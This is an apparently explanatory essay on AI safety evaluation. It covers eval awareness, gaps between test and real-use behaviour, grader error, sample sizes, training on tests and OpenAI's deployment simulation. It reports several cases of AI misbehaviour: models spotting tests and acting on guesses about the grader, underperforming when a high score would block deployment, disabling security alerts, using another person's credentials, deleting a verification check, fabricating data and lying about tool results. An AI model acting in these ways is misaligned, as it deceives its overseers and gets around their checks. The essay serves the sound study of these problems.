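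### OpenAI's comparison of a test with real coding work

The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, so a safety test would make it look better than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives evidence for this from work at Apollo Research. When researchers suppressed a model's awareness of the test, it did more covert harm, and when they added awareness, it did less.

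In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. They studied what agents on long tasks decide to do when they come across a warning, restriction or obstacle. For each model, they compared the success rate in a test with the success rate on comparable decisions in real use.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models respected warnings less often as agents in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The real cases came from anonymised Codex records. With gaps of that size, a model that respected half the warnings in the test would respect between 60% and 87% of them in use.

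The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. The rates in real cases are still far above the 0.01% of Codex conversations in the metagaming study. But Hsu and Arnesen looked only at real cases comparable to the test, while Schoen and Nitishinskaya sampled traffic in general and checked flagged conversations by hand. The two studies also used different models. An agent may have more reason to suspect a test when it has just run into a prohibition than when it is doing routine work, such as renaming a variable.

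What the models thought the test measured mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Attempts in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 46.1% overall. When the model thought it had to resist prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, the success rate was only 22.8%.

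An assistant that is wrong about what a test measures could fail it as a result. Suppose the pharmacy's ordering system contains the note "Do not refill without calling the pharmacist." In real use, an assistant would probably take the note at face value and stop. An assistant that believes it is being tested for prompt injection may treat the note as a planted instruction, ignore it and send the refill.

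The difference between 61.3% and 22.8% does not prove that the guess caused the failures, because clearly worded warnings might make it easier both to guess the test's purpose and to do the right thing. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment that varied what they told the model. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective substantially raised the success rate, and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it.

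This is good evidence that a model's understanding of the objective affects its behaviour in the test. The evidence that recognising a test has no effect by itself is weaker. The models' outputs already described most test cases as evaluations, so telling the models this gave them little new information. A stronger experiment would use test cases that models rarely recognise as tests, and would tell half the agents that they are being tested.

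### Why recognising a test can improve or worsen behaviour

Hobbhahn's result and OpenAI's are compatible if models tend to do what they think the grader wants. When the wanted behaviour is obvious, recognising the test improves the result. For example, a model that suspects a test of covert sabotage can easily work out that it should not sabotage anything. When the purpose of the test is ambiguous, the model may pursue the wrong goal. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model that is supposed to refuse a dangerous instruction could correctly recognise a test of alignment and still conclude that the grader rewards following every instruction.

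One of their experiments also shows that the consequences of a test affect how much a model reasons about being evaluated. They told the model that it was in an evaluation. In one version, scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, scoring below the threshold would. During training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform on purpose.

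*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports this explanation with a different model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. Both count as evaluation awareness, so a developer that treated them as the same thing would miss this difference.

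*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Anthropic's models, using a task that tempts them to cheat. When a line added at the start said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. OpenAI, by contrast, found that announcing a test has no significant effect. The wording may explain the difference, because the added line also hinted at what the test measured, and a model told that its behaviour is being studied can guess that it should not cheat. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it "very tentative", and the figures cover only one task and one added line.

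Recognising a test can push a model's results in either direction, so a developer needs to know the direction and size of the effect as well as how common recognition is. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and found that awareness of a test was connected to something the model did in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader knows that many of the results may be distorted but cannot correct them.

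Models can also form beliefs about oversight in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that a model which behaves well only because it expects monitoring may behave badly where it expects none. They note that a model working with sensitive data may conclude that the company is less likely to log its actions. An ordinary comparison of tests with use would average such cases with monitored ones and could easily miss the difference.

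### What six models and a rough match can establish

According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen say that the match between test cases and real cases is approximate. A difference in difficulty could therefore produce a gap in results even if no model ever recognised a test. Suppose a model respects 90% of clear warnings and 30% of subtle ones. If 40% of the warnings in the test are subtle, it succeeds 66% of the time. If only 10% of those in real use are subtle, it succeeds 84% of the time. This 18-point gap comes entirely from the difference in inputs, and it is well within the range OpenAI found.

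The experiment with stated objectives does not rule this out, because it took place inside the test. It shows that changing the model's idea of the objective can change the test score, but not that this explains the whole gap. The reported averages suggest that it may not. The success rate was 15.2 percentage points higher for attempts with the correct guess than for attempts overall. Raising the overall rate by that much would have closed the smallest gap in the study but less than half of the largest. This is only a rough check, because the averages combine six models and the effect may be larger for some of them.

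OpenAI could test whether the gap comes from different inputs or from the model recognising that it is being tested. It could turn real Codex cases into test cases, keeping the same files and warnings, and run them with as few signs of a test as possible. If the gap disappeared, either explanation could still be right. Adding the signs of a test back to the same cases would then show how much of the gap was due to recognition.

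Six models is also a small sample. If each were equally likely to do better or worse in the test than in use, all six would differ in the same direction by chance one time in 32. But the models come from one company and may share much of their training, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. They also all took the same test, and a test of whether agents leak private data, or whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, might show the opposite gap.

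The study gives good reason to believe that this test underestimated how often these models respect warnings in comparable Codex work, but no reason to assume that safety tests in general make models look less safe than they are. The pharmacy's developer therefore could not add 20 points to its own test result and call the product safe.

### Why rankings may survive when absolute rates do not

OpenAI reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in use, and concludes that the test remained useful for comparing models. This is plausible even with large gaps. If the test lowered every model's score by 20 points, the order would stay the same. When the gaps vary, as they did here, the order survives only where the differences between models are large enough. Three invented models with gaps inside the reported range show what can happen:

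| Model | Success in the test | Gap, in percentage points | Success in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 12 | 67% |
| B | 45% | 15 | 60% |
| C | 30% | 35 | 65% |

The test is fairly good for choosing a model, since model A performs best both in the test and in use. Models B and C swap ranks because C's success rate drops much more in the test than B's does. If the developer's standard requires a success rate of at least 60%, all three models fail in the test but meet the requirement in use, so the test is useless for checking that requirement.

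A test that is too pessimistic can lead a developer to hold back the better of two models, or to add restrictions that users do not need. It can also make progress look larger than it is. Suppose a new version treats real warnings exactly as the old one did but is better at guessing what the test measures, so its score rises from 46% to 61%. The developer might credit the latest safety training, although users would see no change. To detect this, the developer would have to compare test results with real use again for the new version. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track the gap directly.

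## What makes a measurement in the developer's own setting sound?

To track the gap between a test and real use, a developer needs sound measurements of both. In December 2026 OpenAI described three ways it measures alignment, which is how reliably a model behaves as intended. It runs fixed tests built from known failures, observes models during training and in use, and has AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour (adversarial auditing).

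| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Whether a known failure became rarer or came back in a new version | Unknown failures, and the rate in use |
| Observation in use | How often a failure occurs with real users | Failures that the monitoring misses or that have yet to happen |
| Adversarial audits | That a failure is possible, and what triggers it | How often it occurs in use |

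OpenAI repeats its fixed tests on successive generations of models. The tests for GPT-6.2 check, among other things, whether agents work around explicit denials, hide the obstacles that kept them from finishing a task, or obey other agents that have no authority to instruct them.

Observation can reveal behaviour that no test designer thought of. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a news summary in Japanese, describes a case from inside OpenAI. A user told an agent not to send messages to Slack. The agent took this to include the monitoring system's notifications and disabled the security alerts. A developer that has seen such a case can write a fixed test for it and look for the same behaviour in other traffic.

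OpenAI's audits found a model that used another person's credentials to finish a task, one that deleted a verification check because it was holding up the work, and one that made up replacement data without telling the user. HeadTopics notes that the audits cannot establish how common such behaviour is in actual use. The audits' results also depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. An auditor tries whatever seems most likely to work. If someone gets one dangerous answer from the pharmacy assistant in 500 attempts to confuse it with similar brand names, that rate reflects the auditor's skill as well as the assistant's weakness.

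The pharmacy's limit of 20 dangerous answers per 100,000 concerns frequency, so the developer has to check it by observing real use or a close imitation of it. An audit would be better for checking a rule that nobody should be able to make the assistant order tablets of double the strength, because a single successful attempt shows that the rule has been broken.

### What to count as a failure

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting such tests. It defines a safety evaluation as a measurement of how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm, rather than what it can do. In one of its examples, a person with no harmful intent asks for the right dose of a drug, and a wrong answer could still cause harm.

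Refusal rates are a poor measure of safety because refusing can also be harmful. Ryan quotes Anthropic on conversations about suicide and self-harm: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." Business Standard reports that Anthropic wants a model to withhold instructions for a cyberattack but still explain how an organisation can defend itself.

The pharmacy's developer could test two versions of its assistant on 100 requests that it should decline, such as how to get sleeping tablets without a prescription, and 900 that it should answer. Version A declines all 100 improper requests but also 300 of the proper ones. Version B declines 95 of the improper requests and 9 of the proper ones. A test that used only the improper requests would score A at 100% and B at 95%, even though A declines a third of the requests it should answer. Adding up the errors gives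 300 for A and 14 for B, but this gives an unnecessary refusal the same weight as a dangerous answer. It is better to report the two error rates separately and set a limit for each in the standard.

In its advice on wellbeing evaluations, Anthropic also asks researchers to include cases of different severity and report results for each level. It suggests splitting a complicated judgement into several pass-or-fail questions. For the pharmacy, a grader could check separately whether the dose was right, whether the answer included a necessary warning, and whether the order matched the prescription. A single score out of ten wouldn't show which of these went wrong.

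The format of the questions can also affect the results. Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that seemingly minor choices make a difference, such as whether a question is multiple-choice and how the options are arranged. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) illustrates this with an exercise in which readers name the capital of Laos from memory, then pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Pharmacy customers don't offer the assistant four possible doses to choose from, so a multiple-choice test would probably make it look more knowledgeable than it is.

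*Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 study of construct validity in benchmarks, advises designers to define the phenomenon and then measure only that. If the pharmacy's grader also marked down answers for being curt, its count of dangerous answers would include some that were correct.

### Long conversations

Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic in which a user presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and the user's intent to target vulnerable people is clear only from the whole conversation, so a grader that saw one reply at a time would pass every reply.

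Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to what the tested model says, which a written script cannot do. If the pharmacy assistant asks which cold remedy the customer took, a scripted customer may carry on with the next prepared line, and the rest of the conversation no longer makes sense. But simulated conversations develop differently each time, so the developer should run each scenario several times and average the results.

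Simulated customers may also be more patient and articulate than real ones. Anthropic asks grant applicants to say how their simulated users might differ from real people, and to check the simulations against real usage where they can. The pharmacy's developer could compare how long simulated and real customers' messages are, how often each group misspells a medicine, and how soon they give up.

Anthropic's scoring fails a whole conversation if it contains a single inappropriate reply. Under a rule like this, longer simulated conversations will produce more failures even if the model has not changed, so a developer should compare versions only on conversations of similar length.

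Making a test more realistic can make it less safe to run. Developers run some evaluations with safeguards off to measure the model's baseline behaviour, and the model may then probe systems outside the test. According to Ryan, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access after incidents of its own, and it added live monitoring to the web-search tests that still needed a connection. This was a sensible precaution, but a model may behave differently without internet access, so the developer should report the restriction with the results.

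### Checking graders against experts

Developers usually need a model to grade answers because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of them. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has found that such graders can overlook harmful information, favour longer responses and prefer models from their own company. Anthropic advises grant applicants to consider grading with a different model from the ones under test, and to read a sample of the transcripts themselves.

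Ideally, experts label a set of responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the developer compares their labels with those verdicts. But the experts may disagree with each other. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes research by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology on how many people should rate each item. The researchers built a simulator of human ratings, calibrated it on five real datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures, and tried thousands of ways to divide a rating budget. The usual three to five raters per item were often too few to compare models reproducibly, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten.

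Some graders may need fewer than ten experts per answer. The study also found that using a few raters on each of many items works best when the aim is to match the majority's verdict. Two pharmacists, with a third to settle disputes, may be enough to judge whether a dose exceeds the maximum on the leaflet, because that question has a correct answer. Judging whether a reply to a distressed customer was kind enough is more like the questions in the study, so the developer should have more people rate each reply.

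Anthropic's TASTE benchmark covers a related task, judging AI safety research proposals. The tested model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. Judging a proposal is much more open-ended than spotting a wrong dose, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the researchers agree with one another.

### How many answers the developer needs

If a developer checks 100,000 independent answers and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. A model that fails on average three times per 100,000 answers would produce no failures in this test about 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 per 100,000, or more generally about 3 divided by *n* after *n* answers without a failure.

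By this rule, the pharmacy's developer could show that its assistant meets the limit of 20 per 100,000 with only 15,000 answers, as long as none of them was dangerous. But a good assistant would often fail such a small test by bad luck. The table gives the largest number of failures that keeps the 95% upper bound below 20 per 100,000, and the chance that an assistant with a given true rate would pass.

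| Answers checked | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5 per 100,000 | Chance of passing if it is 10 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0 | 47% | 22% |
| 50,000 | 4 | 89% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 12 | 99.8% | 79% |

An assistant whose true rate is 20 or more has at most a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests. The extra answers therefore mostly reduce the chance that the developer rejects a good product.

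Anthropic's rough guide for wellbeing evaluations is at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and at least 1,000 for single questions. If a model fails none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate for similar items is about 3,000 per 100,000 with 100 items and 300 per 100,000 with 1,000 items. Tests of this size can compare models on difficult scenarios where failures are common, but they are far too small to check the pharmacy's limit.

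Finding out whether a change made the assistant safer takes even more data. Suppose the developer hopes that a new version has reduced dangerous answers from 10 to 5 per 100,000. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of answers it needs from each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p₁* + *p₂*) / (*p₁* − *p₂*)².

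Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For failure rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005, the formula gives about 470,000 independent answers per version. The developer would then expect about 47 failures from the old version and about 24 from the new one. With only 100,000 answers per version, it would expect ten and five, and counts that small often differ by five by chance.

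### When most of the flags are wrong

These calculations assume that the grader makes no mistakes. If the true rate is 10 bad answers per 100,000, a grader that catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones will flag 8 bad answers and about 100 good ones, so only about 7% of its flags will be correct.

This grader still agrees with the experts on 99.9% of answers. A grader that never flagged anything would do slightly better, at 99.99%, because it would be wrong only about the 10 bad answers. When failures are rare, a developer should therefore report sensitivity and specificity instead of overall agreement. Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it does not flag.

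With both figures, the developer can correct the count:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Here *p* is the true failure rate, *q* is the share of all answers that the grader flagged, and *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity as fractions. The formula follows because *q* is the sum of the flagged bad answers, *p* × *Se*, and the flagged good answers, (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*). In the example, *q* is 0.00108, *Se* is 0.8 and *Sp* is 0.999. The numerator is 0.00008 and the denominator is 0.799, which gives 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000.

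The correction only works if the developer knows the specificity very precisely. If the developer believed the grader wrongly flagged 0.09% of good answers instead of 0.1%, the same flags would give an estimate of about 22 per 100,000, which is over the limit. If it believed the rate was 0.11%, the estimate would be below zero. To estimate that rate to within 0.01 percentage points, experts would need to label about 380,000 good answers.

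A more practical approach is for experts to read every flagged answer, about 108 per 100,000, which removes the false alarms without any estimate of specificity. The 8 confirmed failures then need correcting only for those the grader missed. Dividing 8 by the grader's sensitivity of 0.8 gives an estimate of 10. If the grader had caught 80 of 100 known bad answers, its sensitivity would probably lie between 71% and 87%, and the estimate would move only between about 9 and 11. Chance variation in the number of confirmed failures would affect the estimate far more.

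Bad answers on which to measure the grader's sensitivity are still hard to find. In this example, experts would have to read about 50,000 unflagged answers to find one that the grader missed. The developer can use failures from fixed tests and audits instead, but these may be more blatant than failures in ordinary traffic, which would make the grader seem more sensitive than it is.

Grader errors also make it harder to compare versions. If the true rate fell from 10 to 5 per 100,000 answers, the number of flags would fall only from about 108 to 104. Detecting that difference from flags alone would take more than ten million answers per version. If experts confirmed every flag, it would take about 590,000 per version. The experts would read roughly 1,250 flagged answers in total, which two pharmacists could do in a few weeks.

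### Repeat customers and rare topics

Answers to the same customer are not independent. If a customer asks about the same pair of medicines ten times and gets the same dangerous advice each time, the developer has found one problem, and counting the answers as ten independent failures makes the result look more certain than it is.

If every customer contributes the same number of answers, the effective sample size is the actual size divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of answers per customer and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same person. For example, if *r* is 0.05, 100,000 answers from 10,000 customers are equivalent to about 69,000 independent answers, and the comparison that needed 470,000 answers per version now needs about 680,000. If all of a customer's answers succeed or fail together, the 100,000 answers are equivalent to only 10,000. A test with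 no failures would then give an upper bound of 30 failures per 100,000 answers, which is over the pharmacy's limit. The same result from 100,000 independent answers would have met the limit easily.

The developer can deal with this by treating the customer as the unit when it calculates uncertainty. It could also sample one answer from each customer, but to estimate the failure rate per answer, it would then have to weight each sampled answer by the number of answers that customer received. A simple average would give someone who asked a hundred questions the same weight as someone who asked one.

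Sampling some topics more heavily than others can reduce the work. Suppose 2% of the pharmacy's answers concern taking two medicines together, and 450 per 100,000 of these are dangerous, compared with 1 per 100,000 of the rest. The overall rate is then about 10 per 100,000, so a random sample of 20,000 answers would contain only about two dangerous ones. If experts instead read 10,000 answers about combinations and 10,000 others, they would expect to find 45 dangerous answers among the combinations and probably none among the others.

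Dividing 45 by 20,000 would give 225 per 100,000, more than 22 times the true rate, because the sample heavily overrepresents risky questions. The developer has to weight each group by its share of real traffic, as with the pharmacy's set of hard prompts, but this time it has measured all the numbers it needs. The weighted estimate has about half the margin of error that a random sample of the same size would give.

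This method, called stratified sampling, works very well for finding failures to study but less well for proving that a product meets a limit. In the example, even if 10,000 ordinary answers contain no failures, the failure rate in that 98% of the traffic could still be as high as 30 per 100,000, so the developer could not rule out an overall rate above 20 per 100,000. To do so, it would need to review several times as many ordinary answers, most of which would contain nothing of interest. If the developer sampled only the risky topics, it could miss a new kind of failure on a supposedly safe topic.

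### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Ryan reports that the first priority in Anthropic's guidance is to define what to measure before testing. Researchers in medicine and psychology often go further and preregister a study, putting the hypothesis, sample size and analysis on record before they see any data. A developer can do the same in a dated document.

A small change in the definition of failure can change the verdict. If the pharmacy's developer finds 14 dangerous answers in 100,000, the upper bound is about 22 and the assistant fails. Someone then rechecks the 14 and reasonably argues that two were only unclear. With 12 failures, the bound is 19.4 and the assistant passes. The two answers may have been harmless, but nobody rechecked the answers marked acceptable for harmful ones. A rule for borderline cases written before the test would have applied to both groups.

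Testing many outcomes can also produce a misleading result. A developer that compares two identical versions on 20 independent kinds of failure, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparently significant difference. Choosing one main outcome in advance avoids this. The developer could also demand stronger evidence for each of the 20, but that would nearly double the number of answers it needs. Checking the data five times as they come in and stopping at the first significant result similarly raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

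The grader also has to stay fixed, and keeping its instructions the same is not enough to ensure this. Scale's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance for Reliable Enterprise Evals*, an article from a company that evaluates AI agents for businesses, reports that identical tests with model graders gave results that differed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. It attributes this partly to model providers changing their systems and partly to the way those systems process many requests together. To reduce the variation, Scale combines the verdicts of three graders whose instructions have the same meaning but slightly different wording. The company had a method to promote, and the figures come from its own experiments, but developers can easily check for the problem by grading the same answers twice.

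To compare an old and a new version of the assistant, the developer should mix their answers together and grade them at the same time, without telling the grader which version wrote which answer. Any drift in the grader then affects both versions about equally. Averaging three graders would not help much if the versions were tested separately and the provider replaced the graders' underlying model between the two tests.

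Business Standard reports that Anthropic also distinguishes between observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, and causal tests, which examine whether an intervention changed the behaviour. The developer should state in the plan which kind of claim it intends to make. The claim that a filter keeps the failure rate low, for example, is causal and needs a comparison without the filter.

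### Tests that guide training

A well-designed internal test can still lose its value in use, for example when the developer uses it to choose among versions of a model. If ten versions each give 10 dangerous answers per 100,000 on average, and each is tested on its own 100,000 answers, there is about an even chance that the best one will give five or fewer. The developer would pick that version and might announce that it had halved the failure rate, but on new questions the rate would return to about 10 per 100,000. Retesting the chosen version on new answers removes this error.

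Training causes a problem that is harder to fix. If the test contains 50 dangerous pairs of medicines, the developer can train the assistant on its mistakes until it handles all 50. The assistant may have learned to check ingredients, or only to recognise those pairs. The developer cannot tell which from the test, because the assistant passes either way.

A dispute about the alignment assessment that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 centred on this problem. The objection was that Anthropic appeared to run the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training, use the results to guide that training, and release a version once enough tests came out well. Any model released this way passes the tests, because passing them is the condition for release. It might be well behaved, but it might also have learned to behave well only in cases like those tested, or be deceptive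 and recognise when it is being tested.

Training a model on a safety test can make a pass much weaker evidence that the model is safe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer initially thinks there is an 80% chance that its model is safe. If safe models pass the test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time, a pass should raise the developer's confidence to 95%. If training on the test has taught unsafe models to pass 90% of the time without removing the underlying problem, a pass should raise it only to 81%.

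Members of the team that wrote the assessment replied, partly in a personal capacity, that this did not describe their work well. They said it was accurate for some ordinary behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests. For deception and similar problems, they had relied less on a fixed list of tests and more on investigators who kept changing their approach. They had not trained the model very hard against these findings, and they gave less weight to tests that had influenced training. They had also examined earlier snapshots and similar older models, and thought that a model's deception would probably have shown at some stage.

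These replies weaken the objection without removing it. Changing the tests makes them harder to memorise, but a developer that keeps training until its investigators find nothing has selected a model that they cannot catch. One team member conceded that much of the concern still applied, and the team acknowledged that it had not reserved any tests for the end. Its strongest reply was that the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. Anthropic's case for release relied on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and on protections against misuse. That was a reasonable defence of the 2025 decision, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

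The obvious remedy is to hold some tests back, but this is hard. If a reserved test reveals a serious problem, the developer will try to fix it and then run the test again, so the test begins to guide the work. The critic who raised the objection recognised this and suggested that developers could at least get feedback from some tests much less often than from others. A developer can also record which tests influenced training and replace those first.

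Evidence from actual use is a further check on whether an improvement is real. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that tests are most useful when their tasks match the kind and length of those in real deployment. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed in internal use, and it says that improving on them led to safer behaviour in production. This is the right comparison, but OpenAI gives no figures for it, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement carried over to production. The pharmacy's developer could make the same check with next month's conversations, because customers will ask about pairs of medicines that were not among the 50 in the test.

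## Can a developer forecast behaviour before release from its own traffic?

A developer can use deployment simulation to estimate, before release, how a new model will behave. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI described and tested this method in June 2026. The developer takes conversations that people have already had with the current model, removes the current model's last reply, has the unreleased model write a new one, and counts the failures in the new replies. Conversations after release show how the new model actually behaves, but only after customers have received its mistakes.

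OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2, gives two kinds of evidence about deception, meaning replies that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. Some came from tests, such as questions about images that the testers had removed. The rest came from an A/B test, in which a company gives different users different versions of a product, so some people were using GPT-5.2 before its release. A monitor that read the model's reasoning found deception in 1.6% of this traffic. That figure describes real use, but OpenAI could count the deceptive replies only after people had received them.

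In the same month, December 2025, Williams, Raymond and Carroll published a post about what they called production evaluations. The June paper uses that post's categories of misaligned behaviour, slightly refined. By spring 2026, OpenAI was replaying real conversations to estimate the failure rates of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 before release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the process "still experimental" and reports significant biases in some estimates.

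### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and deletes everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close to the real product as the developer can make it.
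3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, freezes the grader's instructions for each kind, and counts how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

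If the developer samples the last message from the pharmacy customer with the painkillers and the cold remedy, the new model receives the whole exchange, including the old model's earlier answers, and writes only the final reply. This replay gives the model few signs that it is being tested. It can't show what the customer would have said next, but in preliminary experiments Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

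In the paper's notation, *X* is the new model and *Y* is the one already in use. *X* → *Y* means that *X* answers prefixes taken from *Y*'s conversations. For a kind of misbehaviour *c*, the simulated rate is *r*<sub>c</sub>(*X* → *Y*), and the realised rate, measured after release, is *r*<sub>c</sub>(*X*). The developer uses the simulated rate to forecast the realised rate. OpenAI, for example, used *r*<sub>c</sub>(5.4 → 5.2) to predict *r*<sub>c</sub>(5.4) when it forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2.

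The audit in step 3 is harder than a search of real traffic. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI finds unlisted failures in past conversations. Reasoning models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then judge whether the assistant caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's written rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, and the assistant wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake was discovered because the user ran the code and complained. A replay stops at the new model's reply, so nobody runs the code, and the audit has to detect the danger without a complaint.

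Even a failure that the audit flags may not reach a human reader. OpenAI tested the monitor it uses for coding agents by removing one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a failure nobody had anticipated. OpenAI reports that the monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but gave fewer than half of them the 3 they deserved. At the time, people mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4.

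### What OpenAI tested

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. From these four deployments they could make three forecasts, one for each model after the first. They tracked 20 categories, 11 of which concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging a user's emotional dependence. The other nine include lying about what a tool returned, claiming to have finished work that was not done, and saying in the reasoning that the conversation is a test.

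Besides business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attachments, the researchers left out employees' conversations, coding work in Codex, temporary chats and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. People may well prefer a temporary chat for a question about suicide or drugs, in which case the most sensitive requests would be underrepresented in both the forecast and the check after release. The forecast and the check could then agree but both be too low for ChatGPT as a whole.

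### Direction of change

OpenAI compared how well the simulation and its set of deliberately hard prompts predicted whether a failure would become more or less common. The hard prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes to predict over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts did so in seven.

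Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts concern extremism. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation is right in nine cases out of ten and the hard prompts in seven out of ten, which is a much smaller lead. Ignoring the extremism cases altogether would be unfair, because prompts that every model passes are a poor guide to what will change. But the rates of extremist content are tiny. The largest relative change in the comparison was a rise in such content from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies.

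Neither method did much better than chance on the 14 smaller changes. The simulation predicted the direction of eight correctly, and the hard prompts nine. The simulation's one error on a large change was an important one, because it predicted a fall in disallowed sexual content between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, when the rate actually rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

### Actual rates

To check a limit such as the pharmacy's 20 dangerous answers per 100,000, the developer needs the rate itself. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

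| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was almost exactly right about the threefold rise. The forecasts in the last three rows would have misled the developer, because they predicted that each behaviour would be less common than in GPT-5.2, but each became more common.

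Across all three releases, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But even a forecaster who copied last year's figures would get a high correlation, because some behaviours occur hundreds of times per 100,000 replies in every model and others only a few times.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the pharmacy's developer forecasts 15 dangerous answers per 100,000, an error of up to that size means the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 22.5, so the assistant might or might not meet the limit. The developer would need a forecast of about 13 or less to allow for the median error, and half of all errors are larger. To allow for an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, the developer would need a forecast below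 1.

### The assumption that nothing changes

A developer can also forecast by assuming that the new model will fail at the same rate as the old one. Williams and colleagues predicted in advance that the simulation would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support their prediction. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

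They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result. If graders find *K* failures in *N* replies and the forecast rate was *p*, the penalty per reply is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

For each of the 20 categories, the researchers subtracted the penalty for "no change" from the penalty for the simulation, so a negative difference favours the simulation. They then averaged the differences. To check whether chance could explain this average, they recalculated it for every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the differences. About 66% of the resulting averages were at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one (*p* = 0.66). With only 20 categories, this does not prove that the two methods are equally good, but it gives no reason to prefer the simulation overall.

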